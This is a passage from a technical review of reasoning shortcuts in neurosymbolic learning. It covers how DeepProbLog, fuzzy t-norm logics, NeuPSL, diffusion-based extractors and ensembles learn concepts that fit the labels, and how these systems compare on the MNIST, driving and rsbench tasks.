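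Van Krieken and colleagues proved a general condition that a set of remappings must meet for an independent extractor to mix them. For each true vector, the vectors that the remappings could put in its place must be all those that share certain fixed concept values, with every other concept free to vary. If the extractor is to express every possible weighting, each true vector may have at most one alternative, and the two may differ in only one concept. In their example of a task that passes, the label equals the first bit and the second bit has no effect. They consider such tasks meaningless in practice.

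The independence assumption does not remove deterministic shortcuts. Assigning probability 1 to a concept vector such as (1, 0) is the same as assigning probability 1 to each of its two values, so an independent extractor can represent any deterministic shortcut exactly. But it usually can't represent uncertainty between that shortcut and the intended solution, which might have exposed the error.

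Ambiguous inputs cause a different problem. If a truck blocks part of a car's view, the concepts describing what is behind it may be statistically dependent, and an extractor that treats concepts as independent can't represent that dependence even with perfect training.

### Whether independence is to blame for overconfidence

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) made the earlier case against the assumption in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*. They proved that the usual loss functions make networks that make it overconfident. They also showed that the best solutions are usually disconnected, so any path from one to another passes through worse ones. In XOR, for example, the correct label has a probability of only one half at the midpoint between (0, 1) and (1, 0).

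Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) disagreed in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, attributing the preference for a single solution to an improper use of neurosymbolic methods. Their test task used the rule "not both bits are 1". Van Krieken and colleagues replied in 2025 that this task has no shortcuts for an independent model. The label is 0 only when both images show a 1, so the network learns to recognise a 1 from those pairs. It then learns to recognise a 0 from pairs with different digits.

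The experiments in that reply support part of each position. Independence was useful on the task without shortcuts, where the independent model reached 99.9 percent concept accuracy. A model that chose among all four vectors at once reached only 69 percent with the same loss, because its design did not encode that (0, 1) and (0, 0) share a digit.

On XOR, the model with four outputs did not assume independence but still had a calibration error of 45 points when trained with the usual loss. The error fell to about 7 points when van Krieken and colleagues changed the loss to reward an even spread over all vectors that fit the label. The independent model got only 51 percent of the labels right with the new loss. The training objective is therefore a second source of overconfidence, as Faronius and Dos Martires suggested, but only a model that can represent dependent concepts benefits from a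 better objective.

Probabilistic logic does not require the independence assumption. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, call independence "a modelling choice" and list several systems that represent dependent concepts. DeepProbLog can also do so if the programmer adds facts to the program. For XOR, one could add a hidden coin toss that decides whether to flip both digits. Each outcome gives one of the two solutions, so the program expresses their mixture. But standard benchmarks supply a fixed program without such additions, so the systems tested on them usually treat concepts as independent.

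### Ensembles and diffusion models

One way to obtain a mixture is to train several extractors. BEARS, a 2024 method described in the survey by Marconato and colleagues, trains an ensemble and rewards its members for finding different solutions. Averaging the members removes the independence assumption that each one makes. If one member mistakes pedestrians for red lights and another mistakes red lights for pedestrians, the average is uncertain about both concepts but stays confident about green lights, on which the members agree. The average still predicts the labels correctly because every member does. Five to ten members were enough in practice.

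*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) uses a single extractor instead. Its method starts with a vector in which every concept is masked. At each step, the network predicts the masked concepts independently of one another from the image and the concepts revealed so far. The method then reveals some of these predictions and repeats until no concept is masked.

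The concepts in the final vector can depend on each other even though the model treats them as independent within each step. In XOR, the model might first reveal the left bit, with equal chances of 0 and 1. At the next step it can use that value to set the right bit to the opposite. Repeated runs then produce (0, 1) half the time and (1, 0) the other half. To predict a label, the system samples many concept vectors, applies K to each and takes the most frequent result.

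The training loss has three parts. The first trains the network to restore masked concepts. Since the true concepts are unknown, the model samples its own candidates, favouring those that fit the label. The second part rewards correct labels, using the probabilistic sum described above. The third rewards entropy, a wide spread of probability, so that the model doesn't settle on one solution too early.

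Van Krieken and colleagues compared these models with BEARS on three tasks that have shortcuts. The table shows the version of BEARS built on DeepProbLog. For the two digit tasks, it shows the diffusion model whose entropy term spreads probability only over vectors that fit the label. Computing that term for BDD-OIA took too much computation, so the model there spreads probability over all vectors. The concept scores are accuracies for the digit tasks and F1 scores for BDD-OIA. F1 balances missed concepts against false alarms.

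| Task | Concept score, BEARS | Concept score, diffusion | Calibration error, BEARS | Calibration error, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | 43.3% | 71.2% | 36.8 | 4.6 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 0.5% | 20.3% | 28.8 | 2.6 |
| BDD-OIA | 19.3% | 18.5% | 16.0 | 18.9 |

On the digit tasks, the diffusion model's confidence matched its accuracy much more closely than BEARS's did. Both were far better calibrated than plain DeepProbLog, whose calibration error was 69 points on MNIST-Half. The diffusion model's label accuracy stayed above 98 percent on both digit tasks. On BDD-OIA, BEARS was slightly ahead in both columns.

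The gain in concept accuracy is harder to interpret. The labels in MNIST-Half fit three readings equally well, so the gain must come from how training divides belief among them. The choice of entropy term strongly affected that division. When the term spread belief over all vectors on MNIST-EvenOdd, concept accuracy fell to 0.4 percent and calibration error rose to 21 points. Even the better version identified only a fifth of the MNIST-EvenOdd concepts correctly, so its main benefit there was better-calibrated uncertainty.

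Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Moose*, tested both approaches in a system that learns concepts with the help of ontologies, which are formal vocabularies like those biologists and hospitals use to organise their terms. BEARS had better concept accuracy, and the diffusion model had better calibration. The calibration result agrees with the earlier results on the digit tasks but the accuracy result does not, so the accuracy advantage may depend on the task.

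These diffusion models produce concept vectors for a given picture, not the picture itself. Van Krieken and colleagues leave an extension to generative tasks for future work. Their results therefore concern neurosymbolic predictors with a more flexible extractor, and training does not require the concepts to contain enough information to rebuild the input.

### Scallop and DeepStochLog

Marconato and colleagues extend the argument to other probabilistic systems, including Scallop and DeepStochLog, without proving it separately for each. DeepStochLog assigns probabilities to the steps of a grammar derivation, and the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all derivations that lead to it. If the network assigns all the probability to one reading of the input, the derivation based on that reading has all the probability, so a deterministic shortcut still gives the right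 answer. Mixtures of shortcuts also enter the sum in the same way as in DeepProbLog.

Scallop can save computation by keeping only the k most probable proofs of an answer. This does not affect a deterministic shortcut, whose single proof has probability 1, but it may affect a mixture. If a mixture splits its probability equally between two proofs of the right label, Scallop with k = 1 counts only one of them and gives the label a probability of one half. Scallop therefore has the same deterministic shortcuts as DeepProbLog, but the approximation can change which mixtures fit the labels perfectly.

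## Fuzzy logic and probabilistic soft logic: degrees of truth

A fuzzy system calculates a formula's degree of truth directly from the degrees of its parts, whereas a probabilistic predictor adds up the probabilities of combinations of concepts. The fuzzy calculation takes little computation, but the inference layer no longer has information about which concepts go together. Losing this information can have a large effect when degrees fall between 0 and 1, though it makes no difference when every degree is exactly 0 or 1.

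### Three versions of "and" and "or"

A fuzzy logic defines "and" with a function called a t-norm. Most systems define "not a" as 1 − a. Together these determine "or", because "a or b" is equivalent to "not (not a and not b)". Three t-norms are in common use.

| Logic | a and b | a or b | 0.5 or 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 0.75 |
| Gödel | the smaller of a and b | the larger of a and b | 0.5 |
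| Łukasiewicz | a + b − 1, but at least 0 | a + b, but at most 1 | 1 |

All three agree with ordinary logic when every degree is 0 or 1, so changing the operators removes none of the deterministic shortcuts.

### Half a red light and half a pedestrian

The last column of the table gives the degree of "stop" when the car sees a lone pedestrian and assigns 0.5 to each of the two concepts. This degree reaches 1 only under Łukasiewicz logic, so training can still raise it under Gödel logic and the product operators.

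The product and Gödel versions of "or" reach 1 only if at least one part has degree 1. The Łukasiewicz version reaches 1 whenever the degrees add up to at least 1, so 0.7 for "red light" and 0.3 for "pedestrian" satisfy it as fully as the correct labels would. Łukasiewicz logic therefore has shortcuts that the other two lack.

The concepts can be further off when the rule has more reasons to stop. If the rule also includes stop signs and all three concepts have a degree of 0.4, the degrees sum to 1.2, which Łukasiewicz logic caps at 1. "Stop" is then completely true, although each concept is closer to false than to true. Marconato and colleagues warn in their survey that the best fuzzy solution may not correspond to any true-or-false solution of K. That happens here, because rounding the degrees makes all three concepts false and leaves no reason to stop.

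Whether accuracy reveals the poor concepts depends on how the system makes predictions. Logic Tensor Networks first pick the most probable concepts, so they would round all three to false and let the car drive on, an error that would show up in the accuracy. A system that applies the Łukasiewicz formula to the raw degrees would correctly stop the car, so its accuracy would not reveal the problem.

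Exact satisfaction is also a stricter standard than some systems use. De Smet and De Raedt's definition of neurosymbolic inference lets a fuzzy system accept every state whose degree of truth exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the product operators would accept the half-and-half answer too, because they give it a degree of truth of 0.75.

How a designer writes the rule also matters, and the XOR of two bits is an extreme example. It can be written as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". Suppose both bits have degree 0.5 and the rule uses the Łukasiewicz operators. In the first version, "a or b" has degree 1 and "a and b" has degree 0, so XOR is completely true. In the second, "a and not b" has degree 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, and so does "b and not a", so XOR is completely false. Rewriting K without changing its meaning can therefore change the list of uncertain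 shortcuts.

### Whether fuzzy systems satisfy extremality

These extra shortcuts matter for the theorem that removing all deterministic shortcuts also removes the uncertain ones. The theorem requires extremality, which means that mixing two concept vectors with different labels always weakens the support for the best label. Marconato and colleagues state that extremality holds for Logic Tensor Networks whenever the operators come from t-norms. This is too broad, because Łukasiewicz "and" is a t-norm and extremality fails when it is used in the driving rule.

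Each concept vector gives the values of "red light" and "pedestrian", in that order. The vector (0, 0) means "go" and (1, 1) means "stop", each with degree 1. An even mixture of the two vectors gives both concepts a degree of 0.5. Łukasiewicz logic then makes "stop" true to degree 1, the same as for (1, 1). Extremality requires a lower value for the mixture, so it does not hold here.

The fuzzy layer can't do better, because it receives only two numbers. An even mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1), for which "stop" is certainly right, produces the same two numbers.

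| Belief | Probability of "stop" | Product | Gödel | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half (1, 0), half (0, 1) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Half (0, 0), half (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |

Only the probability column, calculated from the full mixture, distinguishes the two rows. Łukasiewicz logic accepts both mixtures, including one that a probabilistic predictor with dependent concepts would reject. Product and Gödel logic accept neither, so they exclude one that the predictor would accept.

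The survey's statement is correct for the product and Gödel operators if each label has a formula built from "and", "or" and "not". Under these operators, such a formula reaches degree 1 only when the concepts with degree exactly 0 or 1 make it true regardless of the other concepts. In a mixture of two vectors, those are the concepts on which the vectors agree. If a label reached degree 1 in the mixture, both vectors would therefore have that label. Extremality concerns only vectors with different labels, so no label can reach degree 1 in the mixtures it covers.

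The two logics thus allow uncertainty only about concepts that can't change the label, such as whether a pedestrian is present when the red light is already certain. Rounding such a concept's value to 0 or 1 gives a definite concept vector with the same label. Any uncertain shortcut under these logics can therefore be rounded to a deterministic solution, which is not true of Łukasiewicz logic.

When the theorem's condition fails, its conclusion can fail too. Suppose a network reads three images separately, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the label is 1 if at least one image shows a 1. The training data contain only three 0s or three 1s. The task has no deterministic shortcuts, because reading 0s as 1s would give the wrong label for three 0s, and reading 1s as 0s would give the wrong label for three 1s. Under Łukasiewicz logic, however, the network can read every 0 correctly but give "this is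 a 1" a degree of only 0.4 when it sees a 1. The three degrees again add up to more than 1, so the correct label gets a degree of 1 even though the network favours the wrong reading of every 1. The product operators would give the label a degree of 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78, so training would continue.

The survey cites an appendix by Bortolotti and colleagues on which models are extremal, but the appendix covers fewer cases than the survey's sentence does. It proves extremality for probabilistic logic, where the label's probability is a weighted sum over concept vectors. It then treats Deep Symbolic Learning, which learns its rules and reasons with fuzzy logic. Because this system always picks the single most probable concept vector, averaging over many inputs gives the same weighted sum, and the proof does not need to evaluate a fuzzy formula on intermediate degrees of truth.

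The appendix's third case is the concept bottleneck model, which replaces the logical rules with a learned linear layer. The proof holds only if the layer strongly favours one label for each concept vector. On digit addition, a trained model satisfied extremality for 95 percent of the pairs of concept vectors with different labels and violated it by at most 0.0014 for the rest. These cases do not address t-norms in general.

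### How the operators steer training

Two fuzzy systems can also learn different solutions in training. Gradient descent changes each degree of truth in proportion to its effect on the formula's truth value, and the operators determine that effect.

For an image of a lone pedestrian, an untrained network might give "red light" a degree of 0.6 and "pedestrian" 0.4. Under Gödel logic, the degree of "red light or pedestrian" is the larger of the two, so training raises only the concept that starts higher, even when it is the wrong one, as it is here. Under the product operators, the formula's degree increases at a rate of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 with "red light" and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 with "pedestrian", so training raises both but raises "red light" faster. Under Łukasiewicz logic, the two degrees already add up to 1, so the formula is fully true and training changes neither.

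Other images can change the outcome because training on them adjusts the same network. The calculation shows only that the operators move training in different directions from the same starting point.

The same mechanism can improve concepts. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (van Krieken, 2024) gives the example of a network that classifies a traffic light as red and green at once. A rule against this combination produces derivatives that lower one of the two degrees, which provides a training signal for a concept without labels. With the product operators, the rule "not both" has the degree 1 − rg, where r and g are the degrees of red and green. If r is 0.9 and g is 0.6, raising green lowers the rule's degree more than raising red by the same amount, so training lowers green faster. This helps if the higher degree was the correct one, and otherwise it reinforces the mistake.

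### Satisfying a rule without learning from it

A rule of the form "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so a network can satisfy it by making P false everywhere and never learning Q. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, and it is easy to confuse with a reasoning shortcut.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, tested this by removing only the labels of the 6s from the MNIST training set. In their place, they supplied the rule that if an image turned upside down is a 9, then the image itself is a 6. A network that can recognise 9s should be able to learn to recognise 6s from this rule.

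Most methods didn't get there. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs. The last three columns concern only images of 6s.

| Method | Accuracy on all digits | Rule satisfied | Rotated image not read as 9 | Image read as 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 89.4 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 0.0 |
| Semantic Loss | 85.5 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepProbLog | 88.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
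| Li and colleagues | 98.8 | 98.9 | 49.7 | 97.7 |

DL2 gives each statement a penalty, adding the penalties of statements joined by "and" and multiplying those joined by "or". Without the rule, the network read most of the upside-down 6s as 9s. Training with the Semantic Loss, DeepProbLog or DL2 stopped this, which satisfied the rule, but the network still did not recognise a single 6. About a tenth of the digits are 6s, so such a network can reach an accuracy of just under 90 percent at best.

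A short calculation suggests why. The rule is that if the rotated image is a 9 (P), then the image is a 6 (Q). If P and Q have degrees of truth p and q, the rule has degree 1 − p(1 − q) under the product operators. The probability used by the Semantic Loss is the same if P and Q are independent. When p is 0.7 and q is 0.01, lowering p increases the rule's degree at a rate of 0.99, while raising q increases it at a rate of 0.7, so making P false is the easier way to satisfy the rule. Training on the labelled images adds to the problem because none of them is labelled 6, which keeps pushing q down.

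The successful method starts by rewriting the rule as "not P, or Q" and gives each half a loss that measures how far it is from being true. For example, if a condition requires a confidence of at least 0.95 and the network's confidence is 0.10, the loss is 0.85. A weighted average of the two losses then replaces the usual "or", and the weights are trained together with the network. For a conjunction, the weights move towards the part with the highest loss, and for a disjunction towards the part with the lowest.

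Once the weights of a disjunction have settled, the average equals the lower of the two costs, which amounts to a Gödel "or". The benefit comes earlier, while the weights are still changing. In an example by Li and colleagues, a number v must satisfy either v² ≤ −1, which is impossible, or 3v ≥ 2. At the starting point v = 0, the impossible condition has the lower cost, 1 against 2, and its slope is zero, so a method that uses only the lower cost stops there. With equal weights, the second condition pushes v upwards and training finds a solution. In the digit experiment, the weights likewise kept "the image is a 6" as an option long enough for the network to learn it.

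Li and colleagues also replaced the hand-tuned weight that usually balances the rule against the ordinary training loss. They treat the rule's cost as a random quantity that should be zero, so both losses measure the distance between two distributions and can be added directly. The experiments tested the method as a whole, so the gain may not come from the "or" alone.

The learned 6s carried over to USPS, an older collection of handwritten digits, where the method reached 80.2 percent accuracy, close to the 82.1 percent of a network trained with all the labels. The Semantic Loss reached 48.7 percent, although it satisfied the rule just as often, in 98.8 percent of cases. How often a system satisfies its rules is therefore a poor measure of what it learned from them.

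Vacuous satisfaction differs from a reasoning shortcut in where the error appears. In the digit experiment, the network never output "6", one of the answers it had to give, so ordinary accuracy exposed the failure. A reasoning shortcut gets every label right and only the concepts wrong. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction, though it calls both failures shortcuts. In the first kind, the network satisfies the constraints trivially, and in the second, it learns an interpretation other than the one the rules were meant to enforce.

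The remedies also differ, because a method that prevents vacuous satisfaction can leave the driving shortcut in place. In the driving task, "stop" is true because of a red light or a pedestrian. Learned weights can track which of the two made the rule true for each image, but the labels are correct either way, so training on them doesn't favor the right one.

### NeuPSL: penalties for broken rules

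Probabilistic soft logic combines degrees of truth with weighted rules. *NeuPSL* (Pryor, Dickens and colleagues, 2022) extended it with neural networks, whose outputs serve as the degrees of truth of some statements. Because NeuPSL relies on the Łukasiewicz operators, it is the most important test of the extra shortcuts described above.

In an example by Pryor and colleagues, a network identifies animals in photographs, and other information, such as the captions, suggests that two photographs show the same animal. One rule is that if the first photograph shows a cat and both show the same animal, then the second shows a cat. Suppose the first condition has a degree of truth of 0.9 and the second 0.8. The Łukasiewicz "and" of the two is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7, so the rule requires the conclusion to have at least that degree. The penalty is the shortfall, which is 0.2 if the conclusion has degree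 0.5 and zero if it has 0.7 or more. Functions of this shape, flat at zero and then rising in a straight line, are called hinges.

The system adds up the penalties into a single number, the energy:

E = Σᵢ wᵢ · max(ℓᵢ, 0)^α

Here ℓᵢ is the linear expression for the shortfall of rule i, wᵢ is the rule's weight, and α is 1 for plain penalties or 2 for squared ones. To make a prediction, the system searches for the truth degrees of the unknown statements that give the lowest energy. Because the penalties are convex, the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is higher than the global one, so it is fast even for large problems.

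NeuPSL minimises the energy over all the unknown statements together, which Pryor and colleagues call joint inference, so it can use a clear photograph to determine what a blurred one shows. Joint inference can resolve contradictions between examples, but it doesn't necessarily reveal a shortcut. If the network mistakes every pedestrian for a red light, its labels are consistent across frames and don't violate a rule that links two frames of the same scene.

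Training lowers the energy of the correct labels. For each example, the system sets the known statements to their true values, gives the unknown ones the values that minimise the energy, and adjusts the network and the rule weights to reduce the energy that remains. This loss does not include the energy of wrong answers. In DeepProbLog, by contrast, the label probabilities add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. Pryor and colleagues acknowledge that their loss has degenerate solutions and describe ways to avoid them. In one such solution, every rule weight is zero, so the energy is zero whatever the network outputs.

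### Adding digits that the network half believes

Digit addition shows how the Łukasiewicz operators can affect such a loss. Suppose a designer writes the task as the single rule "if the left digit is x and the right digit is y, then the sum is x + y." Suppose also that, for each image, the network gives the digits 2 and 3 a degree of 0.5 each and all other digits 0.

The conditions "left is 2" and "right is 3" jointly have degree 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, and so does every other pair of digits. None of the 100 versions of the rule constrains the sum, so the penalty is zero for all 19 possible sums. If the label is 17, the energy of the correct answer is zero and training has nothing to correct. This is a graded form of vacuous satisfaction, in which two half-true conditions satisfy the rule without either being false. The system has no grounds for choosing one sum over another, so this isn't a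 reasoning shortcut.

A designer can fix this by adding rules in the opposite direction, such as "if the right digit is 3 and the left digit is not 1, the sum is not 4". When the label is 4, the rule's conditions have degree 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5 and its conclusion has degree 0, so the penalty is 0.5. NeuPSL also allows linear inequalities, such as one requiring that the degree of a sum not exceed the total degree of the left digits that could be part of it, which rules out sums such as 0 and 17.

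With all these rules in place, 5 is the only sum that incurs no penalty, so the half-true digit labels now produce a definite answer. If the images show a 2 and a 3, that answer is correct, even though the network still does not distinguish the 2 from the 3. The repair has turned an empty solution into a genuine uncertain shortcut, at least if the training data contain no pair of 2s or pair of 3s, for which 5 would be wrong.

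As in the driving example, the degrees are ambiguous. They could come from an even mixture of (2, 3) and (3, 2), where the sum is always 5, or from an even mixture of (2, 2) and (3, 3), where it is never 5. NeuPSL answers 5 in both cases. Pryor and colleagues list the general risk as a limitation of their method, writing that real-valued logic may overlook details such as the requirement that values be whole numbers.

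Deterministic shortcuts carry over to NeuPSL more straightforwardly, provided that the rules fully determine the label. If the network assigns degree 1 to the digits 2 and 3, the addition rule penalizes any degree below 1 for "the sum is 5". Because the degrees of all sums must also total 1, the answer is 5 whether or not the digits are right. This requires that the weights stay above zero and that no other rule favor a different answer. Some applications violate the second condition on purpose. For example, Pryor and colleagues also classified scientific papers with a rule that papers which cite each other tend to share a topic. Such a rule is often false, whereas the theory of shortcuts assumes that K is correct.

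### What the digit and Sudoku experiments measured

For their main digit experiments, Pryor and colleagues used only 40, 60 or 80 different images and let several additions share an image. With 40 images, they could make 20 additions of two single digits if each image appeared once, and 30 or 40 if images were repeated. They compared NeuPSL with DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and an ordinary neural network on ten test sets of 1,000 images each.

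Using an image in more than one addition narrows down which digit it can show. If the digits in two images add up to 3, the first can be anything from 0 to 3. If the first digit and the digit in a third image add up to 1, the first can only be 0 or 1. With 40 additions over 40 images, each image appears in two additions on average.

Without shared images, the additions didn't contain enough structure to determine the digits. As the number of additions grew, NeuPSL and DeepProbLog both improved, although the number of images stayed the same. NeuPSL performed best in every setting, by up to 10 percent over the other neurosymbolic systems. Logic Tensor Networks and the ordinary network gained least, which Pryor and colleagues attribute to the fact that these two models handle each batch of additions independently.

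These results show that training usually avoids the empty solution, in which digits get intermediate degrees of truth, because a system that settled on it couldn't add. Since the reported accuracy is for the additions, it doesn't show how well the network reads individual digits. With as few as 20 training examples, a network could fit many of the sums while misreading some digits. Shared images should make that harder, but the experiment provides no direct evidence that they do.

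A second experiment comes closer to measuring concepts. The system receives a 4 × 4 Sudoku grid of handwritten digits and classifies it as valid or invalid. A grid is valid if no digit appears twice in a row, column or 2 × 2 block. NeuPSL reached 70 percent accuracy with about 64 images in 16 puzzles. Two ordinary networks failed to generalise even with 256 images in 64 puzzles, although one of them received the correct digits as input. NeuPSL's neural network learned to distinguish the four digits with 93 percent accuracy without any digit labels.

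A network can tell digits apart without naming them correctly. The Sudoku rules depend only on whether two digits are equal, so swapping the digits' names changes no answer. Four digits can be named in 24 ways, and the 23 unintended ways are deterministic shortcuts. Pryor and colleagues acknowledge that an image of a 3 need not end up in a class called "3". This is harmless for checking grids, and someone who later wanted the actual digits could recover the names from a few labelled images. The 93 percent figure is therefore evidence that the network hadn't merged the digits, but it doesn't show whether the network named them as intended.

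### Layers that enforce the rules

Most fuzzy systems encourage compliance with K but don't guarantee it. Logic Tensor Networks use the rules when predicting, but can still return an inconsistent prediction if the most likely concepts violate K. Marconato and colleagues mention an exception, CCN+, a fuzzy-logic layer that ensures every output complies.

A guarantee of this kind would stop a car from reporting a red light and driving on. It has no effect on a car that reports a red light when it sees a pedestrian and then stops, because that output already obeys every rule. Enforcement can help with some of the shortcuts specific to Łukasiewicz logic. A layer that required the rounded concepts to satisfy K would reject the output of the car that stops for three reasons at 0.4 each, since all three round to 0 and leave no reason to stop. It would still accept 0.7 for "red light" and 0.3 for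 "pedestrian" in front of a lone pedestrian, because these values round to the deterministic shortcut of reporting a red light instead of a pedestrian.

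## Different predictors trained on the same ambiguous tasks

DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks have the same deterministic shortcuts, but they may not learn them equally often. Testing this requires scoring each trained model separately on labels and concepts.

A low concept score is evidence of a shortcut only if the model also predicts the labels well, because a shortcut gets the labels right by definition. A model that scores poorly on both concepts and labels has failed to learn the task. Several apparent differences between architectures disappear after accounting for label accuracy.

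### Models that had learned the task

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues included this check in their first experiment. They used two tasks, digit addition and the XOR of three bits, with every combination of concepts in the training data. For each architecture, they trained models from different random starting weights until 30 of them gave the correct labels a likelihood of at least 0.95. They then counted how many of these 30 had learned a shortcut. In the XOR task, the networks received the bits themselves instead of images, so blurred or unusual handwriting could not cause errors.

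When networks read all the bits or digits at once, every successful XOR model learned a shortcut, whatever its architecture. In digit addition, the shortcut rate was 100 percent for Logic Tensor Networks, 96.7 percent for DeepProbLog and 82.9 percent for the Semantic Loss. The first two rates differ by one model in 30. No count out of 30 models gives 82.9 percent (29 out of 35 does), so the number of Semantic Loss runs is uncertain. Processing the bits or digits separately removed every shortcut.

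High rates are unsurprising here because both tasks allow an unrestricted network so many label-preserving remappings that a random choice would almost never be the correct one. More surprisingly, about one in six of the Semantic Loss models read the digits correctly. Training on images must favour the intended reading to some extent, perhaps because a network tends to treat similar-looking digits alike.

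### Remedies that help one architecture and not another

The second experiment used MNIST-EvenOdd, which still has 35 shortcuts when the network processes each digit separately. Marconato and colleagues trained each system ten times, with and without three remedies. Reconstruction makes the network rebuild the images from its concepts and a description of the handwriting style. An entropy term rewards it for using all ten digits about equally often across the data. Concept supervision gives it the correct labels for the 4s and 9s.

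Each cell below gives the average F1 score for labels, then for concepts, in percent. Marconato and colleagues treat a concept score below about 95 as a sign of a shortcut.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
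| Concept supervision | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 75.4 / 0.2 | 99.6 / 0.1 | 97.9 / 38.1 |
| Reconstruction and supervision | 84.0 / 1.9 | 99.3 / 61.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Entropy and supervision | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

Without a remedy, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks both got nearly all the labels right and nearly all the digits wrong, the pattern expected from a shortcut. DeepProbLog's label score of 85.1 was too low to tell whether it had learned one. With the entropy term, its label score rose to 98.1 while its concept score stayed at 0.1, so DeepProbLog learns shortcuts on this task too.

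With the same entropy term, the concept score of Logic Tensor Networks rose to 53.9, but their label score fell from 98.1 to 81.9, so these models had partly stopped solving the task.

The results for concept supervision are harder to explain. In theory, supervising the digits 4 and 9 removes every shortcut, because one known digit in each group determines the rest. Yet Logic Tensor Networks trained this way still scored 98.1 on labels and 0.2 on concepts.

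The concept score probably stayed at 0.2 in two of the four settings with concept supervision because the supervision had so little weight. Marconato and colleagues found that it interfered with the main objective of Logic Tensor Networks, and they settled on a weight of 0.01, which they used only in those two settings. At that weight, misreading the labelled digits adds little to the loss, so training could still end in the shortcut even though the shortcut no longer minimised the full loss.

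With all three remedies, the Semantic Loss scored 99.5 on labels but only 47.2 on concepts, while the other two systems read nearly all the digits correctly. Its label score is high, so a simple failure to train doesn't explain the gap. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the system is more flexible because it predicts labels with an extra network layer. That layer works from the raw scores behind the concepts and does not have to apply K, so it can predict the right sum even if the digits the system reports don't add up to it. Correct labels from the Semantic Loss therefore don't prove that its concepts comply with K unless the penalty has also reached zero.

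### The same labels, different shortcuts

The architectures differ most clearly on a smaller task in the same paper. The training pairs are again 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3, and the label is the product of the two digits. A network can swap 1 and 3 without changing any product. It can also read a 2 as any digit, because a 2 appears only next to a 0.

Over ten runs, all three systems scored at least 98 percent on the products. Their concept scores were 78.1 for Logic Tensor Networks, 76.1 for the Semantic Loss and 37.6 for DeepProbLog. Logic Tensor Networks and the Semantic Loss never classified the digit 2 correctly. The DeepProbLog model that Marconato and colleagues show in detail classified only the 0 correctly, which means the network had swapped 1 and 3.

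The rule and the labels fit both readings of 1 and 3 equally well, so the preference must come from training. DeepProbLog's concept score varied by only about 0.2 points between runs, so a few unlucky runs cannot explain the preference. An implementation detail could still explain it, because Marconato and colleagues tuned each system's settings separately.

For sums of the same three pairs, all three systems had concept scores close to zero, but only the Semantic Loss learned the labels (99.5). DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks scored about 68 and 67 on labels, so their results aren't evidence of a shortcut. When the networks had to predict sums and products together, every system scored above 98 on both labels and concepts.

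### Driving scenes

Marconato and colleagues tested only DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a collection of real dashcam frames, because it was the only one of the three that guarantees compliance with the traffic rules. Their BDD-OIA results therefore provide no comparison between architectures.

| Training | Labels (F1) | Concepts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Labels and entropy | 72.1 | 48.1 |
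| Labels and concept supervision | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Labels, supervision and entropy | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept supervision only, then fixed rules | 64.8 | 60.3 |

A concept score of about 60 seems to be near this network's limit, since even full supervision of the concepts does not raise it much further. Training on labels alone gives a score about 21 points lower but better driving decisions than correct supervision of the concepts, 71.4 against 64.8. The network therefore makes better decisions when it uses concepts in ways their names do not suggest.

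A label score of 71.4 is well short of perfect, so these models do not meet the strict definition of a shortcut. The pattern of errors is more direct evidence, because for some decisions the network gave the same combination of concepts for every scene. Supervision corrected much of this, except for left turns, for which many of the human annotations were wrong.

### The rsbench suite

Researchers had studied shortcuts on scattered datasets before *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) collected tasks with known shortcuts in a suite called rsbench. For most tasks, rsbench includes a generator for new data, and a program that counts the shortcuts before training.

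The comparison covers two neurosymbolic systems, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, with ten runs each on three tasks. In Kand-Logic, the model must decide whether images of simple shapes in several colours follow the same pattern. SDD-OIA is a computer-generated version of the driving task. Label and concept scores are F1 scores in percent. Collapse is the share of concept values that the model never uses.

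| Task | System | Labels | Concepts | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 94 | 6 | 61 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Logic Tensor Networks | 66 | 5 | 70 |
| Kand-Logic | DeepProbLog | 87 | 25 | 69 |
| Kand-Logic | Logic Tensor Networks | 77 | 35 | 0 |
| SDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 86 |
| SDD-OIA | Logic Tensor Networks | 82 | 46 | 81 |

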